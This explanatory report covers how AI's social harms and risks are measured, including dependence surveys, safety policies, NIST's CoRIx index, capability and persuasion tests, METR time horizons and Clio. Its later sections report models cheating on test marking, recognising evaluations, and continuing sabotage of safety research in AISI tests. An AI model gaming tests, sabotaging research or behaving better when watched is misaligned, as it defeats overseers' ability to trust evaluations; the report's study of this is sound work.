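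Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask about feelings that don't appear in usage records. Ben scores low because he is embarrassed, or because he hasn't noticed how much he relies on the chatbot. Carla's high score may partly reflect loneliness that began before she used a chatbot. Researchers could check for this by also giving people a loneliness questionnaire. If the two scores are almost perfectly correlated, the dependence questionnaire is probably measuring loneliness instead.

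Distress when access ends is closest to the definition, but Carla shows little of it because she switches to another chatbot within the hour. Ana is upset, but about a missed deadline. Someone with no doctor and no close friends may be distressed mainly because the chatbot was the only help available. Researchers also can't cut off vulnerable people to see what happens, so they have to wait for an outage or for a company to withdraw a model. Even then, the people worst affected may not answer a survey.

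The ministry could still learn something useful by combining the three. It might use hours of use to find people to interview, give them the questionnaire, and check after the next outage whether those with high scores struggled more. The ministry would have more reason to trust the scores if they also predicted who sees less of their friends six months later. It should draw its sample from the whole population, since the users of one app may be unusual. It could then estimate how many people would call crisis lines at once if a large provider went offline, which matters more for societal safety than any one person's score.

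### What existing measures cover

Researchers have produced many measures of AI's ethical and social effects, but few of them measure the harm itself. For *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) searched two large computing libraries for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, and added others through citations and expert advice. They screened 1,618 papers and kept 257, which contained 791 measures of how well AI systems follow ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. They recorded which part of the system each measure examines and which attribute it quantifies, then judged what hazard and harm it could indicate.

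Software that approves loans illustrates these links. The attribute is how approvals are distributed among groups, and the measure is the ratio between two groups' approval rates. The criterion, a common rule of thumb, is that the disadvantaged group's rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. If the software approves 60% of one group and 42% of the other, the ratio is 70%, which signals a hazard. The harm is what happens to people who should have received a loan but didn't.

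Fairness accounted for 46% of the measures, transparency for 21%, privacy for 14% and trust for 11%. The hazards with the most measures were therefore unequal results or errors between groups, systems that users cannot understand, and leaks of personal data. Rismani and colleagues found no measures of violence that technology makes easier. They placed 205 measures under harm to society as a whole, but all of these concerned either the environmental impact of AI systems or people's understanding of them. None dealt with cultural, socio-economic or political harm.

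Most of the measures examined a model or its outputs, and only a quarter examined how people interact with the system. The team found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced. Only 27% of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Apart from some work on energy use and emissions, the papers didn't discuss how to track a measure over time, so they offer little help with harms that develop slowly.

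The main search covered only computing papers, the latest published less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Economists and doctors may well have measures for some of the neglected harms. Even then, the link between components and harm would be missing, because researchers would still need evidence that a fairness score predicts what happens to people.

### A safety policy as a measuring instrument

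AI companies also measure a construct when they decide how dangerous a model is. Kasirzadeh analyses the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, in these terms. The construct is catastrophic risk, and the indicators include capability tests, red-teaming results and the conditions in which the company will deploy the model. Anthropic used these indicators to assign the model an AI Safety Level, with stricter safeguards required at higher levels. The levels only rank models by risk, so they don't measure how much riskier a level 3 model is than a level 2 model.

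The levels are valid if they reflect the real risk, and reliable if different evaluators would assign the same level to the same model. Kasirzadeh doubts that they are either. The policy left its upper levels undefined. Red teamers may be less inventive than real attackers, and they can't try every possible input, so their failure to find a danger is weak evidence that none exists. The policy also didn't hold the developer responsible for placing a model at too low a level. Kasirzadeh suggests wider safety margins at the higher levels, so that a model would move up a level even when its estimated risk was somewhat below the threshold.

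Anthropic has run into some of these problems. In October 2024 it disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that one set of tests could not establish the safety margin the policy required. In February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like.

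Two weeks later the company replaced the policy with a rewritten version 3.0. It explained that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because a model could come close to a threshold without the tests showing whether it had crossed it. The laboratory trial in biology did not resolve this ambiguity either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

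The new wording in version 3.0 was still ambiguous. It set one threshold at the point where AI would compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the speed at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress. Version 3.1 specified that it meant the speed of improvement.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July keeps capability thresholds, but its recommendations to the industry replace the safety levels with a requirement that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how its models' capabilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to one another. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.

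The revision answers part of Kasirzadeh's critique. Anthropic now recognises that the danger depends on many developers together, but it has responded partly by promising less. It no longer commits to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic has also replaced the death toll and damage figures that Kasirzadeh criticised with descriptions of harms such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems". This avoids an arbitrary figure, but evaluators will find it harder to agree on what qualifies. GovAI's outside assessment, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

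### The ARIA pilot and its index

NIST also used its ARIA pilot to test a way of combining several kinds of evidence in one score. Amironesei and colleagues describe three tasks: planning a trip, planning a meal and discussing a television series without giving away the plot. These were harmless substitutes for more serious risks. For example, an application that reveals a plot twist despite instructions not to might also reveal private information.

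In the scripted model tests, an engineer sent each application a fixed set of prompts, such as a request for a barbecue menu for someone with coeliac disease. In the red teaming, 51 people tried to make the applications break their rules. In the field tests, 19 people used them as they might in ordinary life. Experts then labelled the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) reports that in their first round of judgements, the experts found 185 broken rules and could not decide in another 111 cases.

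*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST turned this material into the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. NIST converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher numbers mean more risk, and arranged the answers in a "measurement tree", with individual answers at the bottom. It averaged the answers to each question, then averaged the questions into one score from the experts and another from the users. (For parts of the field tests it used the median, or middle value, instead.) It then averaged the experts' and users' scores to get a result for each type of test, except the scripted tests, which had only expert scores. The highest of the three results became the overall score.

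| Application | Scripted tests | Red teaming | Field tests | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The meal planner's overall score comes entirely from the scripted tests, which had small samples. If NIST had averaged the three results instead of taking the highest, the score would have been 4.16. Greenberg and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap between the scripted and field tests. Users may have missed faults that the experts noticed, in which case the high score is a fair warning. The application may handle isolated automated prompts poorly, or the scripts may not resemble the way people plan meals. In either of the last two cases, the scripted tests would lack ecological validity here.

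Because the tree keeps the lower-level scores, a developer can see where a problem arises. Stilted dialogue, unnecessary information and broken rules recurred across the applications, though testers and experts were favourable more often than not. The scores can't be used to rank the applications, because each performed a different task and the method doesn't yet account for measurement error. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* also says the programme is not meant for oversight or certification.

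The pilot index also covered only one type of risk, that an application would fail to do its job properly and consistently. NIST decided which questions were relevant to that construct after it had finished testing, the reverse of the order Wallach and colleagues recommend. An evaluator who works this way can measure only what the questions happened to cover. NIST plans to match questions to constructs at the design stage in future. It has since drafted a more general method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which organisations can use to build assessments around their own goals. A hospital may learn more from a tailored assessment than from a standard one, but a government would find it harder to combine or compare the results.

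### How weights decide a ranking

CoRIx is a composite index, a single number that combines several indicators. Governments could use such an index to compare countries, but the ranking may depend on how much weight each indicator receives. Suppose countries C and D each rate the harm from AI-related hospital outages and from emotional dependence on chatbots, using a scale of 0 to 10 for each. Country C scores 8 for outages and 3 for dependence, while Country D scores 4 for outages and 6 for dependence.

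| How the index combines the scores | Country C | Country D | Safer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.5 | 5.0 | D |
| 30% outages, 70% dependence | 4.5 | 5.4 | C |
| Highest score only | 8.0 | 6.0 | D |

Conditions in the two countries are the same in every row. With a weighted average, D looks safer if outages get more than three-sevenths (about 43%) of the weight, and C looks safer if they get less.

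Changing the scale can have the same effect, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose a score of 10 for outages originally stood for 100 hours offline, and the index's designers change it to 200. The outage scores halve, to 4 for C and 2 for D. With equal weights, C now averages 3.5 and D averages 4.0, so the ranking reverses.

An average also lets a good result in one area offset a bad one in another, which may be unacceptable if the bad one is a failing hospital system. Taking the highest score prevents this, but then C's index would not change even if C eliminated emotional dependence. Whoever sets the weights is deciding how many dependent users are as bad as one hospital outage. This is a value judgement, like those behind risk thresholds, and statistics can't determine it.

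Publishing the separate scores, and the range of weights over which a ranking holds, would at least let readers see the judgement. Greenberg and colleagues define a stricter rule for measurement trees that have the same structure. One tree ranks as less risky than another only if it scores no worse at any point and better at one or more. This rule can't rank C against D, because each is worse on one indicator. Many other comparisons would also produce no ranking, so the rule wouldn't suit anyone who wants a league table, but no ranking would depend on a disputed weight.

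### When an indicator becomes a target

Indicators often become less reliable once people have a reason to change them. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. For example, hours of use might track emotional dependence on a chatbot fairly well until a regulator fines companies whose users average more than an hour a day. A company could respond by making its chatbot less absorbing, but it would be cheaper to end each session after 59 minutes, or to split the product into two apps and report their hours separately. Recorded hours would fall in each case, but only the first response would do much to reduce dependence, so studies that linked hours to dependence before the fine would no longer be a good guide.

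Test scores can become less reliable in a similar way. If test questions end up in a model's training data, its score rises even if its ability does not. Anthropic's policy also warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, so a score could mislead even when the developer is honest.

Evaluators can keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers. But outsiders then can't check whether the questions cover what they are meant to measure. Evaluators can also use indicators from different sources. A company that can adjust its own usage records has much less influence over a university's questionnaire or the number of calls to a crisis line.

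Greenberg and colleagues suggest that measurement trees may reduce gaming because they are transparent, avoid forcing everything into one ranking and include evidence from real users. The ARIA pilot could not test this because NIST was not using it to approve or penalise anyone. A company might even use the transparency to find the indicator that is easiest to improve.

Regulators also need to recheck an indicator after they attach consequences to it. Wallach and colleagues include the effects of measuring among the things evaluators should examine. For instance, a developer that uses a count of demeaning text to decide what to block may also block advice to members of a social group who want to write about their own experience of abuse.

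Anthropic's move from safety levels to arguments also offers some protection, because a developer can't tune a model to a single passing score. But the developer can still choose the evidence that suits it, so reviewers would need access to the test results it left out.

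## Measuring AI systems during development and before release

Much of the evidence developers use to argue that a model is safe comes from tests they run before release. Testers can measure what the model can do, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and what difference its help makes to people. At this stage the developer can still delay the release or add protections. Adding protections becomes harder once millions of people depend on the model, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

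### Capability tests

To test a capability, evaluators give a model a set of tasks and the tools it would have in use, such as a web browser, and limit how long it may work. They then apply a marking rule to calculate a success rate, which they can compare with the rates of earlier models or human experts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems in areas that include cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

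AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports how a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 performed on two kinds of task. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to exploit a flaw in a prepared computer system to find a hidden piece of text. In attack simulations, it has to complete many steps in a row, as a real intruder would. The model continued the earlier upward trend on the challenges and improved significantly on the simulations. The simulation results are more worrying for a hospital, because an intruder who finds one flaw and gets no further does limited damage. But to estimate the harm, a health ministry would also need to know how many hospitals have similar weaknesses and how quickly their staff would notice an attack.

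A low score can be harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, adjusts its set-up on a small group of practice tasks before the full test, and checks afterwards whether the model had a large enough budget. High scores can mislead too, because models sometimes cheat, for instance by exploiting a fault in the marking. METR has several people review suspicious runs and re-mark them where necessary. AISI built an automatic monitor to detect cheating in its tests, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

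Testing for dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in 2026 after an incident during one of them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Safeguard tests

A model may be able to help with a cyberattack but refuse. Developers train models to refuse, add filters that screen requests and replies, and close suspicious accounts. In a safeguard test, specialists send requests that the system should block, and record how many get a harmful answer and how much skilled effort it took to get each one. They should also send harmless requests that look similar, because a system that refused everything would stop all misuse but would be no help to a hospital's security team.

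If testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance that all 300 would fail. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who also made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming that the attempts are independent and nobody closes the attacker's account. A test with no successes is therefore more reassuring when one success would do little harm than when it could help someone start an epidemic.

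The result also applies only to the service the specialists tested. If an equally capable model is available to download, people can modify it to remove its safeguards, so strong safeguards at one company may do little to protect society. Evaluators therefore need to know what else an attacker could use.

### Trials with and without AI

Measuring how much a model helps a person takes a controlled trial, since neither kind of test shows this. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI and compare the groups. For example, 100 novices might attempt a laboratory exercise using only the internet, while another 100 also use a chatbot. If 12 succeed without it and 30 with it, the chatbot has raised the success rate by 18 percentage points.

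The implications for society depend on how many people would attempt the real task and whether the exercise included its hardest parts. The result also depends on the baseline. If the first group had used last year's chatbot, the difference might have been only five points.

Researchers can use the same design to study changes in opinion. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific, a paid survey site, between December 2024 and May 2025. Some of the 19 models they tested were already public, but a developer could run the same trial on an unreleased one.

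Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a 100-point scale, then discussed the issue with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. After the discussion, which lasted nine minutes on average, they rated the statements again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' average opinion and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The whole study covered 707 issues, in areas such as housing, immigration and health. In each part of the study, fewer than 4% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group, and the main results held when the researchers assumed that those people had not changed their minds.

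A conversation with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion by 11.76 points. GPT-4.5, also from OpenAI, moved it by 10.51 points and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.05. The researchers also estimated what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
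| Telling the model to give facts and evidence instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the individual | 0.43 |

Tailoring messages to each voter made little difference here, although many people fear that AI will persuade voters this way. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be about the same size, so the gap in their persuasiveness probably comes from the later stages of training. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a model will be. With extra training aimed at persuasion, a small model that anyone can download moved opinion by about nine points, roughly as much as the older GPT-4o. Testing the safeguards at a large developer would miss the risk from small models trained in this way.

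The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Across the study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate according to an automated check, which the team compared with professional fact-checkers' ratings. When the newer GPT-4o was told to focus on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. More likely, making many claims in a few minutes makes a model both more persuasive and less accurate.

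### From a survey to an election

A ten-point effect does not mean that one person in ten would vote differently. Someone who moves from 30 to 40 on the scale still disagrees with the statement, and a voter who changes their mind about rent control may stay with the same party. The effect also fades, with between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remaining a month later.

The conditions also differed from those of a political campaign. Participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, and nobody from the other side argued with them before they gave their second rating. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with AI outside a survey.

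Uncertainty about how many voters are exposed matters more than the exact size of the effect. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot moves a voter's opinion by ten points and 40% of that shift remains on election day. The average opinion in the country then moves by 0.08 points if 2% of voters have such a conversation, and by 1.2 points if 30% do. The trial measured how persuasive a chatbot is and gives some idea of how susceptible people are, but it cannot show what share of voters will have these conversations.

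The experiment could also understate the effect. People may talk to a chatbot every day for months, and its views could come up when they ask about something else. Models have also changed since early 2025. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found AI more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. AI might also be affordable for a campaign that could not pay thousands of skilled canvassers.

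### What developers report about social impact

Developers publish some of their test results when they release a model. Reuel and colleagues found that these reports covered social impact in much less detail than outside evaluations did, and that coverage varied widely by subject. Developers and outside evaluators both covered sensitive content, such as hate speech, most consistently. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the labour of data workers and moderators, and outside evaluators hardly covered it either.

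Interviews with ten people at organisations that develop models suggest why. One said that companies focus on toxic content because they already manage it as a risk to their reputation. Another said that, given the political climate, bias is "something we downplay". A third said that companies don't report their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Reporting on environmental impact fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023.

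On the team's scale of 0 to 3, Google's reports averaged 1.30, Meta's 1.18, OpenAI's 0.74, Anthropic's 0.51 and Mistral's 0.32. These scores measure how much detail a developer published, not the quality of its tests, so a full description of a badly designed bias test could still score 3. The survey also left out evaluations that developers ran jointly with bodies such as AISI and METR, because these mostly concern other subjects, such as biological weapons. A company can therefore score poorly even if it tests extensively for catastrophic risks.

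Outside evaluators can study bias, harmful content and unequal performance by using the model, but they can't measure the electricity used in training or the pay of data workers unless the developer discloses them. They also concentrate on popular American and Chinese models, so a model that matters in only one small country may get no outside scrutiny. The team accepted only peer-reviewed papers from its search for outside work, which may have raised outsiders' scores.

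A version of the survey appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 machine-learning conference, but its searches ran from July to October 2025, so it doesn't cover models released this year. Developers' average score in the survey fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and rose to 0.66 in the third, when the sample included only 11 models.

### Why development needs its own indicators

Companies use their models before they release them, and a few of those models never reach the public. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described extensive use of its most capable models in its own research and engineering. These models wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products and internal systems. A model with that much access could cause damage inside the company, or through the software it writes, weeks before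 a release would trigger any test.

Governments also have reason to track how much AI speeds up AI development. If progress doubles in speed, a regulator that reviews models once a year will face two years' worth of change at each review. Hospitals and power companies will have half as long to prepare for what the next model can do. A government that wants to set the timing of tests, or a minimum level of human involvement in research, needs some measure of this speedup.

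#### Time horizons

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known such measure. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes with a given chance of success, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI on each task six times and fits a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve has this form:

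success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1 and *h* is eight hours, the AI would succeed on half of eight-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. For work that must succeed at least four times out of five, it would be reliable enough only on tasks of two hours or less.

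*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase each year. The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy. It had already warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the latest models failed relatively few tasks.

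A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 27 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. METR compares AI with people who are new to a project, on tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking, so the result does not show that the model could replace an experienced employee for three days. Performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The 50% figure is also an average, and success rates vary widely between tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, did on tasks close to that length. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would often not have helped.

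Research also involves judgement, which is harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although Kinniment and colleagues found that AI is improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found that acceleration in other tests was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

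The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR happened to give the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the analysis could not check.

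Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

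*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons expected from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Work inside a company is messier than a test, so the two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing. METR's figures may still be good evidence of what models can do on well-defined tasks, but a government concerned about the automation of research should also ask for the companies' data.

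#### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic published a more direct estimate in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It reported that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led.

The increase is so large that it probably reflects some real change, but the exact percentage is less certain. A model may give too much credit to another model, and reasonable people could disagree about who led a project when a researcher chose the question and Claude ran every experiment. The share also depends on whether one counts projects or time. Suppose that in one month Claude leads 26 projects that would each take a person one day, and people lead 74 that each take five days. Claude has led 26% of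 the projects but less than 7% of the work by time. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to present Claude as highly capable, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation without its records.

Even an accurate share would not show how much faster research has become. If Claude instantly finished work that used to take 26% of the working time, and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger because AI also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller if people spend much of the saved time checking results.

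In an Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic (2025) also surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 and examined usage records. Surveys are quick, but people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, so a controlled trial would be better evidence. METR has found such trials harder to run with software developers. Developers who rely on AI every day may refuse to join a group that has to work without it, and those who agree may be the ones who benefit least. METR's *February 2026 progress report* mentions another approach, automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave behind.

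An outside evaluator with access to the company can combine all this evidence, as METR did at Anthropic in October 2026. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI was making its research twice as fast. These views don't necessarily conflict, because capabilities can also improve faster for other reasons, such as more computing power.

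Readers cannot check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the public must then rely on METR's judgement about evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

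### When a model recognises a test

All these tests rely on a model behaving in much the same way in testing as in use. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and published the results in December 2026. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

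This figure makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although it does not show that the model was certain or that it behaved better as a result. If a restaurant's staff know which customer is the health inspector, the restaurant may pass the inspection because its kitchen is always clean, or because the cooks cleaned it that morning.

Testers could try to separate the two explanations by looking only at cases where the model showed no suspicion. If the model showed suspicion in 96% of cases, 1,000 test cases would leave just 40. If it misbehaved in 1% of unsuspecting cases, testers would have a 67% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in those 40. Even in those cases, the model might suspect a test without showing it in the text that testers can read.

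A model's ability to recognise a test affects some measurements more than others. If a model succeeds in a simulated cyberattack, it has the ability whether or not it recognised the simulation. A failure is less conclusive, since a model that recognised the test could have held back. Measurements of what a model tends to do are affected most. For example, AISI tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research. None did so unprompted. In tests of whether a model would continue sabotage that was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 3% and Claude Opus 4.7 never. AISI cautions that its methods are still in development and lists growing evaluation awareness among the difficulties. The zero for Opus 4.7 therefore doesn't establish that its rate in ordinary use is also zero.

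More realistic tests would help, as would comparing test results with records of supervised use inside the company. Developers can also have a second AI system monitor a model as it works by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. This gives evidence from real tasks, but AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

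## Measuring how people use AI after release

Tests before release can measure how often a chatbot mishandles a message from someone in crisis, but not how many people in crisis will write to it. Estimating that number requires exposure data, which covers who uses a system, for what, how often and with what safeguards. Companies hold most of this information, much of it in conversations about health, money or family.

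A company can easily count accounts and messages, but finding out what people want from a chatbot is harder, because someone or something has to read what they wrote. Staff can't read millions of messages a day, and many users would object if they tried.

### How Clio analyses conversations

Anthropic has an AI model read the conversations and pass on only general descriptions. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Imagine a nurse who tells Claude that she gave a patient the wrong dose, and asks how to tell her manager. Clio would process her conversation in five steps:

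1. *Sampling.* Clio draws a random sample of conversations from a chosen period. Anthropic's published studies have mostly covered personal accounts and left out business customers.
2. *Summarising.* A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. The nurse's conversation becomes "advice on reporting a mistake at work".
3. *Grouping.* Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers.
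4. *Removing small groups.* Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. *Describing and checking.* A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group. Another check removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.

Analysts see the groups and their sizes but not the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. They tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

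Analysts using Clio don't have to know in advance what they are looking for. Clio once found many accounts requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked harmless, but the accounts belonged to a spam operation, and Anthropic closed them. Anthropic has also used Clio to find gaps in its safeguards. The company's automatic filters flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and they often wrongly flagged requests for help with a CV.

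The fourth step protects the nurse's privacy but also hides rare dangers. If three people in a month ask for help with a dangerous virus, their conversations will probably be left out of the results. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore switches off the small-group rule and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. Outside researchers get only the version with the rule switched on.

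### What outsiders can check

In 2026 Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, the company could review their work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and details that might help people break its rules. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves.

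The researchers received only categories and percentages, so they couldn't check whether Claude had put a conversation in the right category. They first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But the WildChat conversations were more casual than those with Claude, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories for Claude's users.

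Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes weaknesses in the method. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. Two runs on the same data produce different groups. The published accuracy figures apply to topics and have not been validated for judgements about a user's emotions or the model's behaviour. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to estimate how common a harm is by sorting conversations into fixed categories, and to use the groups only to understand what each category contains.

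Outsiders can download the pilot's results, examine the questions and repeat the method on public conversations, but they still depend on Anthropic for the sample and on Claude for the labels. Privacy is the main reason for these limits. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats and showed that its layers of protection can leak private information.

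### What the published data show

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) is the newest edition of the company's regular study of how people use Claude. In mid-November, Anthropic's index page still listed its last update as 26 June. The previous edition (Anthropic, 2026) used a sample from 5 to 12 February, which contained one million conversations according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The June edition samples conversations every day, but its main text does not give a total.

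Daily sampling reveals patterns that a single week can miss. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more often for emotional support and medical information. A health ministry would want to know this, since many doctors' surgeries close at weekends.

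The index also shows why counting conversations can be misleading. When people write a blog post with Claude in an ordinary chat, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool that carries out longer tasks on its own, the median session that produces a blog post has one human prompt. Two people may therefore use AI equally often but hand over very different amounts of control.

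Anthropic released a more specialised study on 5 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that the study examined 207,049 sessions and found that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions. Scientists in an accompanying survey ranked generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis, so the most common use of AI may not be the one with the greatest effect.

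OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations, when the service had 700 million weekly users. The study found that people mainly wanted help with everyday tasks, such as finding information and getting practical guidance. OpenAI now publishes regular updates through a programme called Signals. One update, based on 100,000 conversations, found that the share of work-related messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* reports that the balance between work and other uses followed past trends, and lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing tasks at work.

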